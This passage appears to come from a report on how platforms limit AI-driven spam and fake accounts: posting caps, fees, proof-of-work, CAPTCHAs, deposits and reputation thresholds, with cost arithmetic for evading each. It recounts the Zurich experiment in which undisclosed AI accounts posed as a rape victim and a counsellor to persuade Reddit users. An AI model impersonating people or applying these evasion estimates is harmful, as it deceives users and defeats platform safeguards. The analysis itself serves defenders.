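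A limit on unanswered messages is a cleverer rule than a plain cap on messages, such as the daily limit that Twitter announced for unverified accounts in July 2023 (Fortune, 2023). If the limit is *q* unanswered messages and a share *a* of messages get an answer, a user can send *q*/(1 − *a*) in total. With a limit of 100, somebody who gets answers to 80% of messages can send 500, while a spammer who gets answers to 1% can send only 101. AI could weaken the rule, because a chatbot that writes well enough to get answers to half its messages could send 200, and the people who answer it are the ones most at risk of fraud.

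### X's limits on reading and automated replies

On 1 July 2023 Elon Musk, the owner of Twitter (now X), announced what became the best-known cap on reading, and one of the least popular. Accounts with paid verification could read 6,000 posts a day, other accounts 600, and new ones 300. Musk blamed "extreme levels of data scraping" and manipulation of the system, and within a day he had raised the limits to 10,000, 1,000 and 500.

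The first limit for ordinary accounts allowed 50 minutes of scrolling at five seconds a post, so many honest users ran into it. A company that wanted to copy a million posts a day under the later limit would have needed 1,000 established free accounts. X had also just stopped showing posts to people who weren't logged in. A cap per account can't limit readers who have no account, so a platform that relies on such a cap has a reason to require people to log in to read. X's current list of limits doesn't include one on reading.

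X's more recent restrictions apply to software. Since 23 February 2026, a program that posts through X's application programming interface (API), its channel for software, may reply to a post only if the post's author has mentioned or quoted the replying account. Cubbins (2026) reported that the rule does not apply to manual replies, automated original posts, large business customers or public utilities. X says in the Japanese edition of its developer changelog, *変更履歴*, that the purpose is to reduce low-quality automated replies. In April, X also stopped allowing programs on any of its standard plans to follow, like or quote through the API.

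The February rule is close to author-neutral because it depends on how a reply arrives and whether anyone invited it. It allows a chatbot's reply that someone pastes into the app by hand, but blocks a handwritten reply sent through the API without an invitation. It also allows replies from a bot that people call on deliberately. The rule did not end automated replies. Five months later, X removed the 42,000 accounts that Montti described as using chatbots to automate them. It's hard to say how much the rule helped without knowing how many such accounts there were before February.

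### When a second identity is hard to get

Caps work better on participants who can't easily take on a new identity. In September 2023, when there was much concern about books written by AI, Amazon limited each account on Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, to three new titles a day. Amazon said the limit was meant to protect against abuse, but it also said it had not seen a spike in new titles, and it let publishers ask for exceptions.

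Amazon's cap of three new titles a day still allows an account more than 1,000 a year, so it restrains only bulk publishers and leaves plenty of room for AI-written books. Amazon reported no spike in new titles beforehand, so a later fall would be hard to attribute to the cap. The cap's strength comes from Amazon's terms, which allow each publisher one account, and from the bank and tax details publishers must supply to collect royalties. An operator publishing 10,000 titles a day would need more than 3,300 accounts with plausible payees, which are much harder to get than email addresses.

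In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, decided to accept no more than six applications a year from any principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project, starting with those due on 25 September. Its notice, *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, explained that some investigators had submitted large numbers of applications, possibly with the help of AI, and that at least one had sent more than 40 in a single round.

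A scientist can't become a second investigator by opening another email account. To submit 60 applications, someone would have to find at least ten scientists willing to sign them and use up their own allowances. The cap therefore makes it almost impossible for one scientist to flood the reviewers. It doesn't guarantee better applications, because it also blocks a productive laboratory's seventh good idea.

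Under the same notice, the NIH also rejects applications that AI has substantially developed. The NIH can enforce the cap by counting names, but to enforce this rule it has to judge who or what wrote the text, which is hard to detect.

Maleki and colleagues illustrate what a firm identity adds with a numerical example. If 200 honest participants each have one channel through which to act, such as a particular device, and an operator controls 50 channels, the operator has 50/250, or 20%, of the influence, whether it spreads its activity over 400 names or 1,000. Few social networks could ask for as much identification as the NIH does, but anonymous credentials that carry a quota may let them cap each person's activity without learning who the person is.

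### Bursts, volunteers and single posts

A cap that is generous on an ordinary day may be too low during a football final or an earthquake. Gadget Review listed people who comment on live events among those hurt most by X's new limits. A fan who posts every two minutes during a two-hour match sends 60 posts, over the daily limit of 50. A token bucket could handle this better. If it held 60 tokens and gained one an hour, the fan could cover the whole match, while an account that posted constantly would average 24 posts a day, less than half of what X now allows. But an operator could get 60 posts at once from every new account, unless new accounts started with a nearly empty bucket.

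Emergency services are harder to accommodate, since a disaster may require hundreds of automated posts. In April 2023 the US National Weather Service warned that Twitter's new limits on automated posting would stop some of the service's accounts from publishing every alert. Twitter restored free access for public emergency services the following month. X's 2026 exemption for public utilities presumably serves a similar purpose. Such exceptions are sensible, but somebody has to decide who qualifies, and local volunteers who report on floods may be less likely to get one than a government agency.

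Caps also hurt volunteers because a few of them often do much of the work. If 100 experts on a forum each answer 30 questions a day and the other 9,900 members together write about 3,000 posts, a daily cap of 10 posts per account would remove 2,000 of the roughly 6,000 daily posts, all of them by experts. An operator who wanted to send 3,000 posts a day could still do it with 300 accounts. A forum could raise the cap for members with a good record, but that would make their accounts more valuable to buy.

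Very active users can be worse off without a clear cap than with one if the platform treats their activity as a sign of automation. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in May 2026 some X users complained that the platform had blocked them for automated or malicious activity. One noted that this seemed to happen to very active accounts, though these are only users' reports. Someone who reaches one of X's published limits gets a message naming the limit and can try again later, which is easier to accept than being accused of being a bot.

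Caps don't help against harm that doesn't depend on volume. An AI account that sends one convincing lie to one well-chosen person stays within any limit. People have done great damage with a single post, without using AI. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. The Dow Jones index fell by more than 140 points within minutes, then recovered when the agency denied the story. A forwarding limit might have slowed the rumour, but a cap on posting could not have prevented it, because any cap has to allow at least one post.

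## Making people pay or work to take part

A platform can require money or effort for every message or account, instead of leaving those below a cap free, and let people decide whether each one is worth it. Meeting the requirement can then act as a costly signal, which shows something about the sender because abusive users would not find it worthwhile. The economist Michael Spence explained the logic in 1973 with the example of job applicants who get a degree partly to show employers that they are capable.

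### When a price keeps abusers out

Let *c* be the cost of sending one message, *a* what the message is worth to an abuser, and *h* what it is worth to an honest sender. Abusers keep sending if *c* is below *a*, and honest people stop if *c* is above *h*. The cost therefore stops abusers without stopping honest senders only if *a* < *c* < *h*, which is impossible when a message is worth more to the abuser than to the honest sender.

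Bulk advertising can meet this condition because each message is worth little. If three recipients in 100,000 buy something and each sale earns the advertiser $50, a message is worth 0.15 cents. Political influence is a harder case. If an operator would pay $100,000 to tip a close local election and thinks 10,000 well-placed replies would do it, each reply is worth $10 to them. The table compares both with an honest user who values a typical message at 20 cents.

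| Price per message | Advertiser (0.15 cents) | Political operator ($10) | Honest user (20 cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | Stops | Sends | Sends |
| $1 | Stops | Sends | Stops |
| $11 | Stops | Stops | Stops |

A price of one cent drives away advertisers and keeps honest users, but any price high enough to drive away political operators would drive away honest users first. Some honest users would also pay much more than others. A volunteer who answers 30 questions a day would pay about $110 a year at one cent per answer.

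The condition assumes that everyone faces the same cost. More generally, the abuser's cost must exceed *a* while the honest sender's cost stays below *h*. A degree can work as a signal because able students find it easier to earn. Platforms want a task that is similarly easier for honest users, but most tasks they have tried are easier for abusers.

### Postage paid in computing time

The best-known attempt began with email, when Dwork and Naor (1992) proposed in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* that a sender's computer should do a small calculation for every message. They rejected a fee because it would make a note between friends cost about as much as a stamp. A few seconds of computing would hardly bother someone writing to a friend, but a bulk mailer would need a great many machines.

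A pricing function is a calculation that is moderately hard to do but easy to check. Doing it a million times must not reduce the work per message. One example is finding a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a large prime. If the prime is 1,024 binary digits long, finding the number takes roughly 1,000 multiplications, and checking it takes one.

The sender's software computes the answer from the message, the time and the recipient's address, then attaches it to the message. The recipient's software checks the answer and discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is out of date. Because the answer depends on the address, sending one advertisement to a million people takes a million calculations.

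Under Dwork and Naor's scheme, users could exempt their regular correspondents from the calculation required to send them mail. Mass mailings, such as a conference's call for papers, would still involve money, because a central authority would hold a secret shortcut that made the calculation easy and would charge for using it. Dwork and Naor suggested passing this fee on to the recipients.

Adam Back independently proposed a simpler version in 1997 that needed no central authority. *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes the method, which uses a hash function to turn any text into a number that looks random. The sender's computer keeps changing a few characters in a line that includes the recipient's address until the line's hash starts with the required number of binary zeros. Each extra zero doubles the average number of attempts, so 20 zeros take about a million. The recipient can check the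 result by computing a single hash. Back acknowledged that when users compete for a busy server, his method favours those with fast processors.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard such a puzzle would have to be. Spammers were then charging advertisers about 0.005 cents an email, so a machine that cost up to $1 a day to own and run had to send 20,000 emails a day to break even. A puzzle that took 4.3 seconds per email would limit the machine to that number. But spammers had once charged 0.1 cents, and they might do so again if puzzles made spam scarcer. At that price, a machine could earn $1 a day above its costs by sending only 2,000 emails, and the puzzle would have to take 43 seconds to limit it to that number.

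A limit of 2,000 emails a day would have been about 33 times the 60 or so personal emails that an average computer sent. That margin fell to about eight times for a slow computer, which needed four times as long as a fast one even for the fairest puzzles then available. Spammers could also use hijacked computers, which cost them almost nothing. If they controlled a million, each email would need a 346-second puzzle to keep spam down to 1% of legitimate email. The average computer would then spend nearly six hours a day on puzzles for its owner's 60 emails.

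Some honest people also send far more email than the average. Laurie and Clayton studied one weekday's records for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Daily limits at these levels would have stopped 0.6% to 1.6% of them from sending all their email. Hourly limits, which matter to people who switch on a computer just to send a batch of messages, would have affected 5% to 13%. These figures are for a scheme that exempts mailing lists, which made up about 40% of legitimate email. Laurie and Clayton concluded that proof-of-work would be plausible only if abusers sent many orders of magnitude more email per machine than honest users did, but the margin they found was a factor of four to eight.

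### Proof-of-work against AI crawlers

Hashcash never caught on for email, but the idea returned in 2025 as a defence for websites. AI companies and others use crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk, which can overwhelm small sites. In a 2025 survey reported by the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory, more than 90% of 66 research repositories had trouble with aggressive bots, often several times a week. Duke University's library catalogue normally gets about one request a second from people. It was getting more than 40 a second when crawlers brought it down, according to Duke University Libraries' *impact of bots*.

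Duke began installing Anubis in June 2025. This free program, released that January, makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle like Hashcash's before the site opens. Duke's sites became much faster. In *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, a discussion among academic publishers, a user from two Finnish publishing services reported that traffic had fallen 60% to 70%, with no reports of blocked visitors. Some blocked visitors will leave without complaining, so the number of complaints may understate the problem. Duke warns that visitors are more likely to be blocked if they have an old browser or have switched off cookies or JavaScript, the language web pages use to run small programs.

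The computing needed to solve the puzzles can hardly explain these results. Ormandy (2025) calculated in *Anubis* that the default puzzle takes about 65,000 attempts, and that a small cloud machine from Google's free tier can make about two million attempts a second. Because one solution admits a visitor to a site for a week, the machine would need about six minutes a week to get into all 11,508 sites that Ormandy guessed were using the program. Even if Duke had required a new solution for every page, the crawlers could have kept up 40 requests a second with the computing power of one or two such machines. Ormandy also found the program's forums full of complaints from people with slow devices.

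Duke's explanation is that many bots can't run the JavaScript the puzzle needs. If so, Anubis is mainly a crude test of the visitor's software and will become less effective as crawlers improve. According to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), even the program's documentation recommends using proof-of-work to supplement stronger methods, such as identifying software by the technical traces it leaves.

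Such a puzzle would do even less against fake accounts, since an operator who already pays for a language model to write each post would barely notice the extra cost. A challenge that requires a language model would cost more. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, tested one in which the visitor has to answer a question about a long passage. Eight models got 96.5% of the answers right and used an average of 1,647 tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to measure usage. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, that is about half a cent, more than the bulk advertiser's message is worth. But Xu and Li designed the challenge to let AI agents in and keep simpler programs out. A platform that imposed it on everyone would make people read a long passage too, which would take time worth much more than half a cent.

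### How CAPTCHAs became a cost

By 2023, bots were often better than people at solving CAPTCHAs, the tests designed so that only people could pass. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023) found that people took between 3.6 and 42.7 seconds on average, depending on the type of puzzle. People read distorted text correctly 50% to 85% of the time, compared with 85% to 100% for bots, most of which scored above 96%. On Google's reCAPTCHA picture puzzles, bots took 17.5 seconds and people took 18, or 22 when the puzzle came up during another task, as it does in real life.

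Later studies of the same Google system reached similar conclusions. *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) compared a bot with one human volunteer and found no significant difference in how many rounds they needed. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), which followed more than 3,600 users over 13 months, concluded that websites should stop using the system.

Puzzle designers have responded with new types of puzzle, with mixed success. *CaptchaAgent* (2026), published in October, solved 46.8% of 225 puzzles of 20 kinds. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, so current models can probably do better. If a site allows repeated attempts, a program with that success rate needs about two tries on average. Liu and colleagues built new puzzles around the weaknesses of AI agents. People succeeded on these 98.8% of the time and took 31 seconds. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, solved 5.9%, and running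 it on the whole test cost about $3,122.

An operator whose AI couldn't solve CAPTCHAs would hire people to solve them. At $12 an hour, the 31 seconds a person spends on a CAPTCHA cost about 10 cents, so it can't cost an operator much more than that. A CAPTCHA therefore works like a small fee, except that honest users spend their own time instead of money.

A small fee might still deter a bulk advertiser if it applied to every message. But platforms usually ask for a CAPTCHA only when somebody opens an account or does something suspicious. An 18-second puzzle costs the operator 6 cents at the same wage. If the account then sends 300 posts, the puzzle adds 0.02 cents to each, well below the 0.15 cents each post might earn. To deter the advertiser, the platform would have to demand a puzzle at least once every 40 posts.

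Some designers now require the user's computer to do extra work. *NGCaptcha* (2025) makes the browser spend one or two seconds on a hash puzzle before it shows the user any pictures. According to the paper, even a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that solved each puzzle in half a second would face a considerable burden in a large campaign. But a million puzzles at that speed would take 139 hours of computing, which costs about $7 at five cents an hour.

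### How AI devalued the cover letter

Writing used to be a better signal than puzzle-solving, because a person had to put thought into every message. Job applications offer the best evidence of how AI has changed that signal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs with a brief letter and a price. Their data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, posted between January 2021 and July 2024 with budgets of $30 to $250.

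Galdin and Silbert had an AI model score letters on how well they fitted the job advertisement. The model gave double weight to signs of tailoring, such as showing that the worker had understood the task, but gave no credit for tailoring if the letter was nearly identical to another by the same worker. To estimate effort, they measured how long workers took to apply after opening the advertisement, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

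In that earlier period, letters that workers spent longer on were better tailored, even when Galdin and Silbert compared letters by the same worker. Workers who put in more effort were also more likely to complete the job successfully if hired. A letter that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less, when the average price was about $149.

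By the spring and summer of 2024, the average score had risen from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, but the same difference between letters was worth only about $15 to employers. A high score no longer predicted that a worker would do the job well. Among letters written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer to write had lower scores. The average job also attracted 63 applications, up from 29, so employers had more than twice as many letters to read.

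A comparison of two periods can't show that AI caused all of this, since the market may have changed in other ways. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) tested AI's effect more directly. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave its AI writing tool to members on its more expensive plans without announcing it beforehand. The study compared workers with and without the tool, using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. Access to the tool made cover letters better tailored, especially for workers who had tailored theirs least before.

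After the tool launched, the correlation between tailoring a letter well and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart, so people who still tailored their own letters lost much of the benefit. The fall was larger among experienced employers, who perhaps noticed sooner that good letters had become common. GPT-4 had come out a month before the tool and may have caused some of the decline.

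Effort still has a little of its value. Workers who spent more time editing an AI draft were more likely to get the job, even though employers could see only the result of the editing, not the time spent on it. Most workers, however, sent the draft with few or no changes.

The consequences for hiring are less certain. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where letters reveal nothing about ability, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often than before and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs in the months after the tool arrived, but they found that employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which makes it harder for newcomers to get started. Galdin and Silbert estimated that reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the differences in workers'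 ability, so employers may have turned to a much poorer guide than the letters had been.

A forum may judge newcomers by whether their first post is thoughtful, and a campaign may count individually written letters, because these take effort to write. With AI, an operator can produce them for thousands of accounts without that effort.

### Prices combined with checks

Requiring payment or effort is more effective when the platform also catches some of the abuse. *Moderating Content-Hosting Platforms* (Ng and Taylor, 2025) models a sender who gains *v* from being believed, whether the message is true or false. Effort alone doesn't help in this model, because an honest sender can prove a message is true only by putting in so much effort that a liar would gain nothing by copying it. That much effort uses up the whole of *v*, so nobody has a reason to join the platform.

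If moderators check a share *I* of messages and delete the false ones, a lie succeeds only some of the time. It is then worth (1 − *I*)*v* on average, so effort costing just over that amount is enough to deter it. If *v* is $1 and moderators check 30% of messages, the honest sender has to spend about 70 cents and keeps 30. Ng and Taylor found that the platform has to check more messages when propaganda is sponsored, when AI makes false messages cheap to produce, or when moderators make mistakes. In extreme cases, no amount of checking makes messages believable.

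By the same reasoning, a fee works if (1 − *I*)*a* < *c* < *h* in the notation used earlier. Checks can therefore make an affordable fee sufficient when it would otherwise be too low. The platform has to recognise false or abusive messages for this to work, but it doesn't have to know whether an AI wrote them.

### X's one-dollar trial

Charging money has an advantage over requiring effort, because AI can do work such as writing a letter for almost nothing, but its operator still has to pay the full fee. X tried this in October 2023, when it began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post, reply, like or repost. They also had to verify a phone number, though bot operators can buy numbers. New users who didn't pay could still read posts and follow accounts. X said the fee was meant to reduce spam and bots, not to make a profit.

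Whether a $1 fee is enough depends on how long an account stays open. X now caps accounts at 50 original posts a day, or 18,250 a year, so over a full year the fee could come to as little as 0.0055 cents a post. Spammers charged almost exactly that per email in 2004, according to Laurie and Clayton. The advertiser who earns 0.15 cents a post would recover the fee after 667 posts, or about 13 days. So the fee would make this kind of advertising unprofitable only if X usually closed the accounts within two weeks.

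Even a fee this small is a bigger burden for some honest users than for others. It was NZ$1.43 in New Zealand, about four minutes' work at the minimum wage, and 42.51 pesos in the Philippines, about half an hour's work at Manila's minimum wage. This is a mild form of a problem that Friedman and Resnick identified with entry fees, which burden the poor at levels far too low to deter the rich. Users who pay by card also give up some anonymity, unlike users whose computers solve a puzzle.

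X does not appear to have published any results from its trial of a fee for new users. Judging the trial would require knowing how many people gave up at the payment page and how many new accounts X later removed for spam, compared with the months before the trial and with similar countries. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the fee from that of the phone check, because the same users faced both. Elon Musk nevertheless said in April 2024 that a small fee for new users was the only way to curb bots, because AI could now easily pass tests meant to exclude it. That is a fair description of CAPTCHAs, but the trial produced no public evidence that the fee worked better.

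### Paid verification

X has much more experience of charging for the blue check. Twitter used to give this badge to politicians, journalists and other prominent people after confirming who they were. In November 2022, soon after Musk bought the company, it began selling the badge for $8 a month without checking identity. Within days, somebody paid for a badge on an account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was now free. The fee did not deter the impersonator, for whom one post was worth more than $8. Eli Lilly had to apologise, and its shares fell by more than 4% the next day, though there may have been other reasons. Twitter stopped selling the badge for about a month.

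Musk argued in 2023 that paid verification raised the cost of a bot by about 10,000% and made bots easier to find through shared phone numbers and payment cards. A monthly fee is a serious expense for anyone who needs many accounts. The bot farm on X in August 2026 had 200,000 accounts, about 200 of which were posting against data centres. The table shows what various fees would have cost its operator over a year.

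| Fee per account | 200 accounts | 200,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| $1 a year | $200 | $200,000 |
| $3 a month | $7,200 | $7.2 million |
| $8 a month | $19,200 | $19.2 million |

Charging for every account would probably have put the whole farm out of business. If a platform charges only for a badge or greater reach, the operator can choose which accounts to pay for, and any serious political campaign could have afforded to pay for 200 accounts.

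A fee also deters spammers less if subscribers get something valuable in return. X ranks subscribers' replies higher, and since July 2023 it has shared advertising revenue with those who attract enough attention. Both benefits make a subscription more valuable to a spammer. If an AI account earns more than its subscription costs, its operator has reason to keep paying, and the fee no longer separates the account from an honest user's.

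There is little public evidence about how many paying accounts are bots. X has not said what share of the accounts it removes had subscriptions, or how quickly it removes them. Outsiders can see which accounts display a badge, but they would have to rely on error-prone detection to judge which of those an AI runs. The European Commission reported in July 2024 that it had evidence of malicious users abusing the badge to deceive people. This shows that a subscription does not keep all such users out, but not how common they are.

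In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One of its three grounds was that the blue check misled users. Anyone could pay to be called "verified", although X did not meaningfully check who was behind the account, and this exposed people to impersonation and fraud. The law does not require platforms to verify their users, but it forbids them to claim falsely that they have. X could therefore keep charging for accounts, as long as users did not think that a paying account holder's identity had been checked.

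The Commission also based the fine on X's restrictions on researchers' access to data, which help explain why so little is known about the effects of X's fees. It found that X's terms prohibited eligible researchers from collecting its public data independently, and that its procedure for requesting access put unnecessary obstacles in their way.

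## Reputation and deposits that can be lost

Everyone who pays a fee loses the money, including the people a platform wants to keep, but users lose a deposit only if the platform finds that they broke the rules. Reputation, such as a seller's ratings or a forum member's points, can serve the same purpose. Users don't hand it over in advance, but a ban destroys it, and rebuilding it may take months. A stake is any money or reputation that an account can forfeit in this way.

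A platform can put an account's reputation or deposit at risk without knowing whether a person or an AI runs the account. But unlike a fee, this requires someone to notice violations and judge them correctly.

### How large the stake has to be

Suppose a post that breaks the rules earns its operator *g*, and the platform penalises a share *p* of such posts by taking a stake *S*. Each violation then costs the operator *pS* on average, so breaking the rules doesn't pay if *pS* > *g*. If a spam post earns 50 cents and has a 5% chance of a penalty, the stake must exceed $10 to make spamming unprofitable. The same threshold applies if one stake covers everything an account posts until the platform catches it, because such an account makes 20 spam posts on average and earns $10 before losing the stake.

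Honest users lose stakes too, because moderators make mistakes. If the platform wrongly penalises 0.5% of honest posts, a $10 stake costs honest users an average of 5 cents a post. Someone who posts ten times a day would lose $10 about every 20 days, or roughly $180 a year. The table shows how this cost changes when the platform catches more or fewer violations.

| Chance of a penalty for a violation | Stake must exceed | Average cost to honest users per post |
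|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2.50 | 1.25 cents |
| 5% | $10 | 5 cents |
| 1% | $50 | 25 cents |

If the platform wrongly penalises a share *f* of honest posts, an effective stake costs honest users an average of at least *gf*/*p* per post. Raising the stake can't make up for the platform's poor judgement, because honest users bear part of the increase.

A fee that deterred the same spammer would cost everyone 50 cents a post. The deposit costs honest users a tenth of that on average, because the platform is ten times as likely to penalise a violation as an honest post. A deposit may still cost them too much if the abuser has a lot to gain. The political operator in the previous section valued each reply at $10, so the deposit would have to exceed $200 and would cost honest users $1 a post, although they valued a typical message at 20 cents.

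### Attention bonds for email

In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) proposed an "attention bond", a deposit on emails from strangers. Each recipient sets the price of the bond, and a stranger's email doesn't arrive without one. After reading the email, the recipient alone decides whether to keep the money or return it to the sender. The recipient can also exempt that sender from posting bonds in future.

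The expected cost to the sender is the bond multiplied by the chance that the recipient keeps it. With a $1 bond, a former colleague who thinks this chance is 2% expects to lose 2 cents, while an advertiser who puts it at 90% expects to lose 90 cents. A $1 tax would cost each of them $1. The bond takes advantage of senders often having a good idea whether their message will be welcome.

Loder and colleagues showed that bonds can do more good than a perfect filter. A perfect filter blocks everything the recipient would rather not read, including a message worth $5 to the sender that would take only 10 cents' worth of the recipient's attention. With a bond, the sender can pay for that attention, and both are better off.

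Recipients could keep every bond. Loder and colleagues suggested several reasons why they might return some, such as to show that they want to continue the conversation or to earn a reputation for fairness that attracts other senders. This seems plausible among business contacts but less so when the sender and recipient will never deal with each other again. Loder and colleagues also accepted that recipients might pretend to have interests to attract bonds, or set the bond so high that senders hold back useful messages.

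John Levine, who writes about email policy, made harsher objections in *Attention Bonds* (2008). He expected swindlers to lure people into writing to them and keep the money. He pointed out that a two-dollar bond would be a large part of a week's spare money for someone in an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who probably couldn't pay it anyway without a bank account. He also objected that no payment system could handle so many transactions, though this is probably less of an obstacle today.

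*Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam* (Joseph and Thevaranjan, 2008) compared postage with a bond held by an intermediary. An intermediary might make payment more reliable, but the recipient would still decide whether the sender gets the money back.

### Why rich operators can afford deposits

Some blockchains, which are shared records that no single company controls, have participants lock up digital tokens as a deposit. This is called staking. The software automatically confiscates some of the tokens if a participant breaks the rules. This works well for violations that a computer can prove, such as signing two contradictory records. A computer can't prove in the same way that a post is fraudulent, so a social network that used staking would still need people to judge posts.

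A refundable deposit ties up a rich operator's money but doesn't spend it. Suppose an operator deposits $10 for each of 10,000 accounts. If money earns 5% interest a year, locking up the $100,000 costs $5,000 a year, or about $96 for the week before an election. A nonrefundable $10 fee per account would cost the full $100,000. Over a year, a deposit *S* costs about *S*(*i* + *q*), where *i* is the interest rate and *q* is the chance of losing the deposit that year. Nearly all of the deterrence therefore comes from *q*, and the operator doesn't lose the deposits on accounts kept in reserve, because those accounts haven't broken any rules. The deposit also keeps out people who don't have $10 to spare, even if they are sure they would get it back.

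Operators may not need their own money. In *Concave is the New Linear*, Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) studied organisations whose members vote with digital tokens, and noted that an attacker can borrow the tokens. They also calculated the cost of winning a vote if each account's voting power were the square root of its holdings, as in the schemes mentioned earlier. On Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, an operator with many accounts could have won a $300 million vote for about $75,000. The same money in one account would have bought less than half a percent of the votes needed.

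Bennett and colleagues proved that a fixed charge per account doesn't solve this problem, since an operator's votes still grow in proportion to its money. A charge that rises with each additional account could solve it. If an operator's first account required a $1 deposit, its second $2 and so on, 500 accounts would require $125,250 instead of $500. But charging this way requires knowing which accounts have the same owner.

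### Standing that takes time to earn

Many sites restrict what new accounts can do until those accounts have a record. On the English Wikipedia, an account generally has to be four days old and have made ten edits before it can change lightly protected articles. For articles on the most disputed subjects, the usual requirement is 30 days and 500 edits. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, has traditionally required 15 points to vote for a post and 50 to comment on other people's posts. Users earn ten points when someone votes for their answer. On Reddit, the moderators of each community can set a minimum account age and minimum karma, a score based mainly on other users' votes.

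Wikipedia's thresholds mostly measure time and activity, while Stack Overflow's points and Reddit's karma measure approval. A waiting period is a weak barrier to a patient operator, because 1,000 accounts can all turn 30 days old together. It can be a greater nuisance to an expert who has noticed a mistake today. However, Friedman and Resnick showed that some burden on newcomers is unavoidable where users can easily get new identities.

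An impatient operator can buy an established account instead, but the threshold still has some effect. Buying an account is somewhat like paying a deposit, because someone who pays $50 for one loses $50 if the platform bans it and can perhaps resell it otherwise. If each violation carries a 5% chance of a ban, the possible loss deters violations worth less than $2.50 each.

AI may lower the price of such accounts, though, because buyers won't pay much more than it costs to build up a new one. Making 500 edits by hand at one a minute takes more than eight hours, or $100 of labor at $12 an hour. Software could probably make them for a few dollars. Approval from other users would be a stronger requirement if AI accounts couldn't earn it.

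### The experiment on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost four million users, without telling any of them. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and they award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind.

The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers replies their AI accounts made to 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. The researchers randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply, and a team member checked every reply for harmful content before it went up. They then excluded posts that had since disappeared from the site, leaving 478.

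| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, given the post and a guess at its author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| AI, given only the post | 17% |
| AI, trained on past replies that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Ordinary users' replies | 3% |

Leaving out more than half the posts may have made the AI's results look better than they were. The Decoder counted 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or just under 8%, though this isn't directly comparable with the 3% for ordinary users.

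The AI accounts also collected more than 10,000 comment karma points, or about 5.6 per comment. At that rate, an account that commented once a day would pass a 100-point threshold in 18 days. According to the draft, no forum user said they suspected that AI had written the comments.

Reddit itself did better than its users at catching the accounts. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the team first launched 34 accounts, but within two weeks Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, hiding their posts from other users. That left 13, so the team had to open about 2.6 accounts for each one that survived. This ratio would matter if accounts cost $20 each, but not if they cost ten cents. The surviving accounts made only 10 to 15 of the roughly 7,000 posts the forum received each day, so a cap on posting would hardly have affected them.

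The experiment is good evidence that AI can earn a reputation where reputation consists of strangers' votes for well-written text. People still checked the comments, but reading a comment takes much less work than writing one, and newer models would probably need less supervision.

This undermines reputation as evidence that a well-meaning person is behind an account. Reputation can still deter misconduct if the operator values it, as someone might after spending months earning karma for an AI account. But the operator's loss is no greater than the effort of replacing that reputation, and AI makes that effort small. In Gatta and colleagues' model, described earlier, a good reputation can also make cheating more tempting to an operator who expects to lose the account soon anyway.

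The forum's moderators wrote in *META*, their announcement to users, that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments and that they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked (CMV Mod Team, 2025). AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The moderators also objected that the team had profiled people from their old posts and had switched to personalised arguments without returning to the university's ethics commission, which had approved arguments based on values.

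Information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen," as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Another researcher asked whether the community could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

The Zurich team replied that people behave differently when they know someone is trying to persuade them. The commission had advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but Ho reported that this advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, though at first it defended publication, saying the risks were minimal. After Reddit threatened legal action, the university said the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit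 Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That kind of test is much more ethical, but it couldn't have shown whether AI accounts would collect karma or get past Reddit's checks. Researchers could have tested that without having an account pose as a rape victim.

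### Trust that passes from one user to another

A platform can give more weight to approval from accounts it already trusts. It might start with a few accounts that its staff have checked. Each passes some of its trust to the accounts it recommends, and these pass on part of what they receive. Fake accounts can recommend one another freely, but they can only share the trust that reaches them from honest users. If ten honest users each pass two points to a bot farm, the farm has 20 points, whether it has 50 accounts or 50,000. SybilGuard, described earlier, depends on a similar bottleneck.

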